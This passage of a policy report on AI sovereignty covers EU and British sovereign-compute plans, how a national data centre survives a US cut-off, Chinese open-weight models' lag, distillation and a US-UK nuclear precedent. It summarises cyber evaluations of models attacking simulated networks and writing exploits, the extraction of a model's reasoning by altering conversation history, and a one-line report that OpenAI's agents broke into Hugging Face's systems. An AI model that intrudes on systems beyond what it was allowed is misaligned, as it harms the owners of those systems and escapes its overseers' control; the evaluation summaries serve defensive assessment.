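European ministers made a broader case on 1 December. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said the EU should speak with one voice and launch an international agreement on AI safety, according to a Politico report cited in UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. His government also wants independent evaluators inside the leading laboratories. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, rejected the idea that AI safety concerns only the regions that build the models, Newsbomb's *Politico για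 Anthropic* reports.

Anthropic had just announced that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the mathematics behind two encryption standards intended to withstand quantum computers. If those standards prove weak, governments everywhere will have to respond, including those that cannot examine the models that found the problem.

Agreed rules could state what security a foreign agency must have, how long it has to wait after American agencies receive a model, and how much notice it gets before losing access. They would not have to give every partner every model. Under such rules, ENISA might still have waited three months for Mythos 5, but it could have planned around the date. Washington would want an exception for emergencies, and no foreign court could stop a president from abusing it. But breaking a published promise to twenty partners would be more politically damaging than ignoring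 a private request.

A common standard would be hard to write for a group as mixed as Pax Silica, which includes both Kazakhstan and Japan. If every member could meet it, American security officials would probably find it too loose. A stricter standard would divide the members into ranks again, which was among the main complaints about the Diffusion Rule. The EU also wants rules that bind others more than itself. Its spokesman said in July that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", while EU officials were in the United States to arrange talks on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity.

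Some governments are already acting without an agreement. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that would gain from their business, told Axios that they are joining Pax Silica and working with American companies where they can, and that they intend to "build around" them where they cannot.

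## Sovereign computing and national models

Governments that want to rely less on American AI companies have mostly started by buying computing power. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the think tank CNAS, lists 185 government-backed projects outside the usual commercial market. Of these, 59 per cent are for infrastructure, such as data centres and supercomputers, 32 per cent are for models and 9 per cent are for data. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

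A state that owns a data centre can still be cut off. The risk depends largely on who supplies the chips, who runs the software and whose model the ministries use.

### The EU's sovereignty package

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, the European Commission proposed a "technological sovereignty package". *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that American companies hold more than 70 per cent of the EU's cloud market, and that the EU spends €264 billion a year, mostly on American IT products and services.

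The package contains two draft laws. The Chips Act 2.0 is meant to expand European chip production. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which affects AI more directly, aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, although Computer Weekly's *EU unveils full-stack sovereignty package to build Euro tech muscle* also gives the date as 2035. techUK's *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists measures including faster approval for data centres, special "acceleration zones" and support for strategic projects.

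The Act would also sort the cloud services that public bodies buy into four levels, which ITPro's *The EU is charting a course to digital independence* describes:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The provider stores and processes data in the EU |
| 2 | The provider shows that it is independent of non-EU states and discloses its software supply chain |
| 3 | EU owners control the provider, and staff may need EU citizenship; the Commission can recognise foreign providers |
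| 4 | The provider fully controls its software supply chain, with no interference from a non-EU state |

Every public body would have to use at least Level 1, while defence, policing and border control would need higher levels. Jahangir reports that the Commission thinks only 1 per cent of public services are sensitive enough for such protection. An American company with a data centre in Frankfurt could therefore keep most of its public customers.

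Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) concludes that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European suppliers. Companies from outside the EU complain that it discriminates against them. Both criticisms could be right, since the Act might exclude American firms from the most sensitive contracts but leave nearly all the others open to them. The Act's four levels concern location, ownership and software, so a Level 4 service could apparently still run on Nvidia chips.

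The package has no settled budget. The Commission said it would discuss financing with member states and the European Investment Bank, according to Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026). A separate plan for AI "gigafactories", with about 100,000 advanced chips each, would cost an estimated €20 billion in public and private money. If those chips were B200s, one gigafactory would match the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated on 18 November, still describes the Act as a proposal. It is not yet legally binding because Parliament and the member states have not agreed on it.

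### Britain's Lumen Sovereign

Britain has chosen to back Lumen Sovereign, which is meant to be the country's first sovereign frontier model. Cosine, a London start-up, leads the work. BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and Leonardo UK have signed memoranda to take part in the design phase, alongside banks and telecoms companies, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026). They will help define the model's uses and security requirements.

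Cosine plans to train the model from scratch on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that cost £225 million. Customers would run it on their own machines, offline if necessary, for work such as cybersecurity testing and checking money-laundering alerts. Cosine aims to have it ready for use by the end of 2026. In late October techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government* still described it as "being developed".

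The available computing power makes the word "frontier" hard to justify. The British government offers each start-up up to 1 million chip-hours, according to *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, a release from its technology department, DSIT. On chips like the H100, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, that is about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, or 1.4 per cent of the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlled weights. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips of that generation. Even with the whole machine, Cosine would need about eighteen months to reach the threshold.

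A much smaller model can still be useful. According to CNAS, a consortium led by the South Korean company SK Telecom trained a national model, A.X K1, from scratch in about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200s. The model has 519 billion weights but uses only 33 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per active weight per token, which gives about 2 × 10^24 operations for the model's 10 trillion training tokens. Cosine could do roughly this much computation with somewhat more than its maximum allowance.

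Britain funds its AI industry mainly through the £500 million Sovereign AI programme, launched in April, which invests in start-ups and gives them computing time. Through a separate £180 million scheme, the government acts as an early customer for British AI firms. It awarded the scheme's first two contracts, worth £3.1 million and £2 million, on 2 December (LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*). The government has also invested in Fractile, a British chip designer, as part of a funding round of more than £500 million (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*).

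ITPro's *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* reports that in September Cosine, BT, Leonardo and other companies asked for at least £20 billion over five years. They would receive some of the money, so the figure is partly a sales pitch, but it is closer to the cost of a frontier programme. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading chip cluster of 2028 will cost $20.6 billion, and £20 billion is $27 billion at $1.35 to the pound.

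### A national data centre after a cut-off

Suppose a mid-sized European state owns a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia B200s, which its ministries use to run language models, and the US government then forbids American companies to supply or support it. How long the centre keeps running depends on seven layers. Any estimate is rough because no US ally has had to keep one running after such a ban.

The first layer is power, and the centre needs about 20 MW. If the electricity comes from the national grid, Washington cannot cut it off, but the grid operator, a saboteur or a storm can. Diesel generators would burn around 5,000 litres an hour, so a store of 360,000 litres would last three days.

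BIS can block new chips but cannot switch off those already installed. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year and the state could not replace them, about 7,700 would still work after five years. A stock of 1,000 spares would cover the first two years of failures. The centre's share of the world's AI compute would shrink much faster, to about a fortieth of its original size in three years if the world total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year.

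The chips need drivers, which are software that Nvidia writes to let programs use them. If updates stopped, an installed version would normally keep working, but the centre would get no more security fixes, and new models might need a newer version. A centre isolated from the internet could probably carry on for years, but a connected one could become unsafe within months, or sooner if somebody discovered a serious flaw.

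Cloud software assigns work to a data centre's chips and controls who can use them. If an American company operates the software remotely, it could shut the service down within hours. If a local company runs American software under licence, the system might keep running until the licence expires or a fault needs the supplier's help. No foreign company can withdraw open-source software that the centre's own engineers can maintain.

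The choice of model matters even more. Access to a closed model on American servers could end in minutes. A developer that installs a copy in the national data centre will probably encrypt the weights and keep control of the key, so the copy might stop working at the next restart or when its authorisation runs out. An open-weight model would run for as long as the hardware did. It would gradually become outdated, but the state could replace it with a newer one, including a Chinese one.

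American engineers on the centre's staff might have to stop work on the first day. Filling one post around the clock takes five or six people, so a state that has outsourced the work cannot replace them with a handful of civil servants. The centre might run unattended for days or weeks before it developed a fault that nobody left on site could repair.

The last layer is law. An American operator must obey American orders even in Europe, but the host government could order it to keep the centre open. A state-owned operator would not face that conflict. The US government could still impose sanctions on it, and banks and suppliers in other countries might then refuse to deal with it.

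The centre stops working as soon as any essential layer fails, so the same 10,000 chips could become useless to the ministries within minutes or keep serving them for several years. How long they last depends mostly on the cloud software, the model and the staff, which cost far less than the chips. A government with a limited budget should secure those three before it orders more hardware.

### What commercial "sovereign" offers change

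American companies now sell products meant to reduce the fear of a cut-off. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford HAI study, sort the cloud companies' offers into three tiers. Applying the test of a cut-off to each gives roughly this result:

| Offer | Who runs it | What it protects | What Washington could still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
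| American cloud with extra controls | The American company | Data, through local processing and keys the customer can hold | The whole service |
| Partner-operated cloud | A local company using American technology | Data, because the operator is outside American jurisdiction | Updates and technical support |
| Disconnected cloud | Vetted local staff on an isolated system | Data and, for a time, continued service | New hardware, licences and updates |

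In France, S3NS runs a cloud on Google's technology and is majority-owned by the French defence group Thales. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has EU-resident staff and separate infrastructure, but Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues think its legal protection is narrower.

Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. The promise has some value, but by making it the companies concede that such an order is possible. A court challenge might come too late if the company had as little time to comply as Anthropic did in June.

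OpenAI offers governments local data storage and versions of its models adapted to their language and needs, but the governments cannot inspect or change the underlying system. A supplier can also withdraw for its own reasons. OpenAI shelved its Stargate project in Britain, which the study calls a sharp blow to the country's sovereign AI ambitions.

The study finds that these offers more often rearrange a country's dependence than end it. Its authors collected public announcements that companies or their partners explicitly presented as sovereign AI, and counted Nvidia "AI factories" in 25 countries and 18 OpenAI partnerships. They did not test any of the products, and they covered only the best-known schemes of five large companies, plus a selection of smaller ones. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the authors advises Google, though these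 ties would be more worrying if the study had praised the products.

### How dependent national projects are

CNAS measured dependence by recording the suppliers and partners that each project disclosed. More than three fifths of the projects named a foreign partner, and four fifths of those involved an American company, so about half of all projects had a known American partner. Nvidia supplied chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that named the open-weight model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama.

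These figures are probably too low because some index entries, such as the one for a planned Spanish supercomputer, do not specify the chips, and few buyers have a realistic alternative to American designs. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent after April 2026. This may partly reflect real independence and partly projects not naming their suppliers.

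The index's investment figures are less reliable because they combine early announcements with money that governments have already spent. In those figures, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of disclosed investment.

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brookings and the Brussels think tank CEPS, concludes that almost no country can achieve full independence in AI. It argues that AI depends on layers ranging from minerals and energy to chips, data, models and skilled people, and that a few countries or companies dominate several of them. A state that builds its own model still needs foreign chips. If it designs its own chips, it still needs a factory to make them, and the factory needs foreign machines.

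They also ranked countries in each layer, using public data on things such as chip production, data centres, large models and internet use. They count China as a leader in every layer, the United States in all but physical inputs, and the EU in all but computing hardware. The ranking relies heavily on judgement, and some of the data are from 2021. It can also mislead, because a country can lead in a layer without being self-sufficient in it. China, for instance, counts as a leader in computing hardware despite Huawei's small output. The argument about the supply chain is much stronger and does not depend on the ranking.

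Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government identifies what it depends on in each layer, finds more than one supplier where it can, and insists on technical standards that let it switch. Both think tanks behind the report take donations from large American technology companies, which benefit if governments keep buying from them. But CNAS reaches the same conclusion about full independence and extends it to the United States, which relies on imported chips and chipmaking machines.

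### The American AI Exports Program

The United States has responded by trying to sell its partners more American technology. In April 2026 the Commerce Department opened applications for the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies compete for federal support to sell "full-stack" packages abroad, which include chips, a data centre, cloud software, models and applications. The administration argues that "real AI sovereignty means owning and using best in class technology", according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026).

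The package suits a country that wants a working system quickly and has few engineers to assemble one. It does little to ease worries about dependence on Washington, because every layer could be subject to US government orders. CNAS doubts that foreign buyers will accept the administration's definition. It wants the program to include open-weight models and to favour bids with local partners, as when the American company MeetKai worked through Honduras's state telecoms company.

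CNAS also warns that keeping everything at home can make a system more fragile. In 2021 a fire at a French company's data centre in Strasbourg destroyed the data of thousands of customers, with no backup elsewhere. When Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Emirates in 2026, local rules on where data could be stored limited the use of backups abroad. A state that wants a national data centre for emergencies therefore needs at least two, or an agreement to keep copies in a friendly country.

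### What confidential computing can and cannot do

CNAS suggests that federal money could help partners pay for confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable to the company operating the hardware. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to process it, and the operator can then read it in memory.

With confidential computing, the processor sets up a protected area and encrypts its memory with keys that stay inside the chip. Before sending anything, the customer asks for proof of what is running there. The chip returns a signed description of its hardware and software, and the customer releases the key to its data only if the description matches the version it expects. If an American court orders the cloud company to hand over a ministry's files, the company can provide only encrypted data.

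The ministry still has to trust the chip's maker, usually an American company, because the signature depends on keys that the maker controls. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from supposedly protected areas. The operator can still see when the ministry uses the system and how heavily. CNAS says the extra charge can also be too high for some markets.

Confidential computing addresses fears of American surveillance well. Its main limitation is that it does not prevent a cut-off, because the operator can still turn off a machine whose contents it cannot read. It can even strengthen a foreign supplier's control, since a developer can use it to lock its model weights inside a customer's data centre and later withhold the key.

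### The case for partial independence

The best reason for a national capability is to keep the most sensitive work going in an emergency. This takes less hardware than many governments seem to assume. Suppose 100,000 officials each put 200,000 tokens a day, about 150,000 words, through a model the size of South Korea's. Each token takes about two operations per active weight, or 66 billion in total. A B200 working at a tenth of its peak speed can process about 3,400 tokens a second, so about 200 chips could handle the load over an eight-hour day. Quadrupling that to allow for busy hours and a second site gives 800 chips, which would use 1.6 MW.

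Such a reserve would handle drafting, translation and the analysis of secret documents, but would not replace Mythos 5 for finding software flaws, where being a year behind can matter a great deal. Britain's Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, therefore recommends keeping access to the most advanced foreign systems while developing some domestic ones. It also suggests exploring a publicly governed British model, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026).

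The second reason is bargaining power. A government that can manage without a supplier for a year is harder to threaten than one whose offices would stop work the next morning. The effect is probably modest, because American developers would lose little if a mid-sized country left. In DSIT's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, the British government sets a more ambitious aim of making Britain so useful in a few areas that others cannot exclude it. Britain's early access to Mythos supports this approach, since it probably came from having a good testing institute rather than a model of its own.

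Being able to change suppliers is also cheap protection. The £3.1 million British contract went to Arondite, a defence technology company, for a system that lets the Ministry of Defence switch between different suppliers' AI models without replacing the underlying system. This would help if a single developer withdrew or raised its prices, but not if the US government cut off all American models at once, unless one of the alternatives was already running in Britain.

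Training a new model from scratch is much harder to justify. A country that wants a model suited to its language and law can often adapt an open-weight one at a fraction of the cost. Countries that each train their own also pay for much of the same work, and have to pay again when their models fall behind. Ten programmes the size of Britain's £500 million fund would cost about $6.7 billion, roughly the projected price of one leading training run in 2028. Spent separately, that money would produce ten models well short of the frontier, which is the main argument for pooling it.

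## China's open-weight models and the limits of denial

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, which any government can download and run without American permission. The best known are DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and Alibaba's Qwen. In 2026 they trailed the best closed American models by roughly four to eight months, depending on the model and the tests. This lag is the best available guide to how much time the United States gains by denying China chips and access to models, although the lag also has other causes.

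### How far the models trail

Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines scores on many standard tests. For each day, it identified the best open-weight model and the last date on which no available model was significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025.

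Epoch AI's definition of catching up is generous. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the model it was compared with in at least 5 per cent of them. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the average lag grows to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Kimi could still count as level with Gemini or a later model because its range of uncertainty ran from 148 to 159.

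Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the gap may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise for the public ones, and American companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It notes that the gap could also be overstated, because evaluators who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can lower the scores.

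CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing office, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about two months behind the frontier on the tests DeepSeek had reported, but eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which included private tests. CAISI had chosen its tests before it saw the results. On its scale, the odds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would solve a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek's.

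An open-weight model can be only a few months behind the frontier and still be much less capable if the frontier has just moved quickly. On the measure used in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, released a week before GLM-5.2, scored 60.

### The lag in hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking skills, because the lag gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download a comparable model without safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

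AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI then had them attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best models at hacking even at its release, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer than the published range.

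The simulated network had no defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The main limitation is that both Chinese models matched closed models released no later than February, before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI does not claim that the same lag would hold, but if it did, an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November.

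Later tests suggest that the April jump was hard to copy. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, reached step 17 of the network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, but the best American models did so for 20 of them on average. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

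The main estimates from 2026 are:

| Evaluator | Model | Skills tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight model each day | General | 4, or 6 on the stricter definition |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September | Open-weight models | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 |
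| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

A model can be dangerous without matching Mythos. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Working from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw because the fix shows where to look.

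### Why Chinese models trail

The best evidence that limited access to chips holds Chinese developers back is how little computation they use in training. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 10^25 operations. Its estimates for American models released in 2025 are much less certain, at 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. In an interview for *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that some Chinese companies mix older Nvidia chips with domestic ones. This is not enough at the cutting edge, so they rent newer chips abroad.

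Training computation does not fully explain how well a model performs, however. Kimi K2.5 came out about half a year after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index, with roughly a ninetieth of the estimated training computation. Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the training that follows the main run, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training also needs chips, but Z.ai could improve its model within two months without repeating the main run, the most concentrated part of the work.

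A lack of money would have much the same effect as a lack of chips, since a company short of either trains smaller models. The French developer Mistral can buy American chips freely, yet its open-weight models have not overtaken the Chinese ones, let alone the best closed models. This suggests that access to chips is not the only obstacle, but it does not show how much of the Chinese lag comes from a lack of money.

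Companies' decisions about what to publish also affect the gap between open-weight and closed models. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, two days before GPT-5. It scored nine points lower than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, slightly more than the average gap of eight points between the best open-weight and closed models in 2026. OpenAI faced no export controls, so a commercial choice alone can produce a gap of that size. Chinese companies also keep some models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max, so open-weight models may understate what China can build. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights only eleven days after launching the model.

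The measured lag also depends on when American developers release their models. If a developer holds back a finished model for 30 days of government review, the measured lag shrinks by a month without any progress in China.

### Distillation

Distillation shortens the lag between Chinese and American models by letting a Chinese developer that lacks the resources to discover everything itself train on an American model's answers. If the practice is widespread, Chinese models would trail by more without it.

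The public evidence of distillation consists mostly of accusations. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model.

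Kimi K3's uneven results fit the accusation. It beat Fable 5 in a ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) but was much worse than the best American models at writing exploits. Fable 5's classifiers block many requests about hacking, so a developer that copied its answers would get many examples of web design but few of exploits. But Moonshot may have trained Kimi for the work its customers pay for.

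American companies have tried to close this route by refusing some customers. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would no longer serve companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operate. The rule excludes a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but not a buyer that hides its owner or uses someone else's account. In October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts at distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic then stopped users from altering a conversation's history, which was a way to extract the model's reasoning.

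### Whether the controls work

The first argument that controls work is that China still trails four years after they began. The best American models remain well ahead on the hardest hacking tests, and Chinese developers told Triolo that they still prefer Nvidia chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes those developers as under pressure from both the US government and American competitors.

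Sceptics of denial can point to how little it has delayed China in practice. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8 in a broad comparison of text answers and cost 40 per cent less. The headline exaggerates, given the hacking results, but many customers do not need the strongest hacking ability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that have driven Anthropic's rapid growth.

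Neither side can say what the lag would have been without controls. Epoch AI's earlier comparison begins in January 2023, three months after the first controls, so it has no baseline from before them. Chinese developers also had smuggled and rented chips throughout, so the 2026 lag reflects leaky controls. The lag's persistence is good evidence that something holds these developers back, but weaker evidence that the chip controls are the cause.

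BIS's restriction on rented chips could provide a better test of whether chips are the main obstacle. If they are, the lag should widen during 2027, although Anthropic's new defences against distillation would make the cause harder to identify. The rule also has a drawback for Washington. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that it will slow Chinese AI companies but leave the whole home market to Chinese chipmakers. Those chipmakers have not kept up with demand, but Triolo thinks they may start to in 2027.

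A six-month lag gives defenders some time to make repairs, but it does little to keep a military or intelligence capability from China. Denial therefore depends heavily on giving defenders early access, which Washington restricted in June even for its allies.

### Why other countries use Chinese models

Singapore is the clearest example of a government building on a Chinese model. RUSI notes that the country's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Qwen is also the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. But download counts do not measure how many organisations depend on a model, and many national projects have used Meta's Llama instead.

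Low prices are part of the appeal of China's open-weight models. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The price advantage is smaller against cheap American models. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the test.

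Control also matters to foreign governments. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a workshop held five days after the June order against Anthropic, reports that they saw the order mainly as proof that Washington had a "kill switch", and worried less about the dangerous capabilities behind the order. For much of their work, they can use "good enough" AI that they can adapt to local languages and run themselves. Stanford FSI expects they may still want the best American models for a few special purposes, and suggests that Washington could offer assured access in return for safety commitments. But it doubts that many governments would trust that assurance.

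### What dependence remains

The version of Qwen that Singapore has downloaded cannot be withdrawn, but running it takes chips, and new advanced chips now usually need an American licence. A country that runs a Chinese model on American chips can therefore depend on both powers, though in different ways.

Singapore also depends on Alibaba for the next version of the model. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, engineers who wanted a newer one would have to repeat much of their adaptation on another company's model.

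Running a model privately also shifts responsibility for safety to the user. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than comparable American models. A ministry can add its own filters, but other people can still run the same weights without them. The ministry would also have to check the model for hidden behaviour, which is hard to find even with access to the weights.

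### Beijing's controls

China may itself limit the supply of its models. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the list of technologies whose export they ban or license, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Fourteen of the additions would ban exports and 26 would require licences. Most concern AI, and they would put AI models on a list that in recent years had mainly covered areas such as rare earths, magnets and batteries.

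The proposal was open to comment for a month, but one part took effect immediately. Companies must register any export of the listed technologies beforehand, including transfers already under way. This applies when a company sells or licenses technology abroad or comes under foreign control, and the commerce ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision with such an interim system, and thinks Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license.

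Publishing weights might count as licensing technology abroad, since open-weight models usually come with a licence that foreigners can accept. ChinaTalk says it is still unclear what would count as exporting a model. If Beijing did require permission to publish, it could stop a strong Chinese model from spreading before anyone downloads it, which Washington cannot do. China's own agencies could still use the model, but Singapore would lose its source of new versions.

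### What Washington has decided

The US government has not banned Chinese open-weight models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the government's voluntary framework for reviewing new models applies to closed ones, and its unpublished text says that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Chinese developers would have had little reason to join a voluntary American review even if it had covered open models.

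Officials have also considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. They have considered issuing an official warning against using the models and adding the models' developers to the Entity List. Zhou reports that, by 15 October, the US government had listed none of these developers over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on the practice. Zhou describes a narrower response made up of bans on government purchases, technical defences at American companies and support for American open-weight models.

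Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the framework could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Kyle Chan of Brookings said the best open models are largely Chinese, so a policy that spares open models also spares China's. In his view, the administration seems to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

The available tools are not well suited to controlling published weights. The Entity List normally restricts what companies can send to a listed firm, not what they download from it, though Axios says a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence. A liability rule would deter large cloud companies but not someone with a private copy. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. For Washington,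 those are probably the chips and American models that Chinese developers use before they publish their weights.

A US ban on Chinese open-weight models would not stop a ministry in Singapore or a criminal group in Russia from using them, and it would take useful models away from American defenders. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

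## Security guarantees: Britain's nuclear precedent and its use for AI

An ally cannot get the newest American models from its own data centre or from China, so its access depends on what Washington will promise. A security guarantee is one state's promise to protect another or keep it supplied, often so that the recipient need not build the capability itself. The nearest historical case is nuclear cooperation between the United States and Britain. The United States promised Britain full collaboration on atomic energy during the Second World War, ended most of it in 1946, and restored much of it in 1958, after Britain had built its own bombs.

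### The wartime promises

Britain was ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research in 1941, when a committee of its scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, but it was slow to answer an American offer of a joint project. By July 1942 the American effort was much larger. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Winston Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset".

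Churchill and President Roosevelt merged the two programmes in August 1943 through the *Quebec Agreement*. Each government promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent. Churchill let the American president decide Britain's post-war commercial rights. The two sides would share scientific research fully, but the knowledge of large plants that Britain would need after the war would be shared only under ad hoc arrangements approved by a joint committee.

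In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments ended it. Roosevelt died seven months later, and the agreement did not bind the next president, Harry Truman. After Roosevelt's death, American officials could not find their copy, which turned up years later among a naval aide's papers, and London had to send them a photocopy.

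In November 1945, Truman and Clement Attlee, the new British prime minister, signed another memorandum with Canada, calling for "full and effective cooperation". According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department adviser Arneson, Attlee believed that these words entitled Britain to American help with its new plants. Truman replied that they covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise before he signed.

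Congress settled the matter in August 1946 with the *Atomic Energy Act*. The Act banned exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also criminalized passing on "restricted data" about weapons, fissile material or nuclear power to help a foreign state. The death penalty, which accounts of the Act often mention, applied only to people who intended to injure the United States. An American who passed secrets to Britain purely to help Britain risked 20 years in prison.

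Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement when they passed the Act, so this secret promise between two leaders did not protect Britain against Congress. Britain published the text only in 1954, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans wanted. Under an arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain accumulated far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. Britain, the United States and Canada made a new agreement in January 1948. The United States got most of the ore, and Britain gave up its say over the use of American bombs. In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, though Arneson concedes that in practice they were more restrictive than Britain would have liked.

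### Whether the cut-off caused the British bomb

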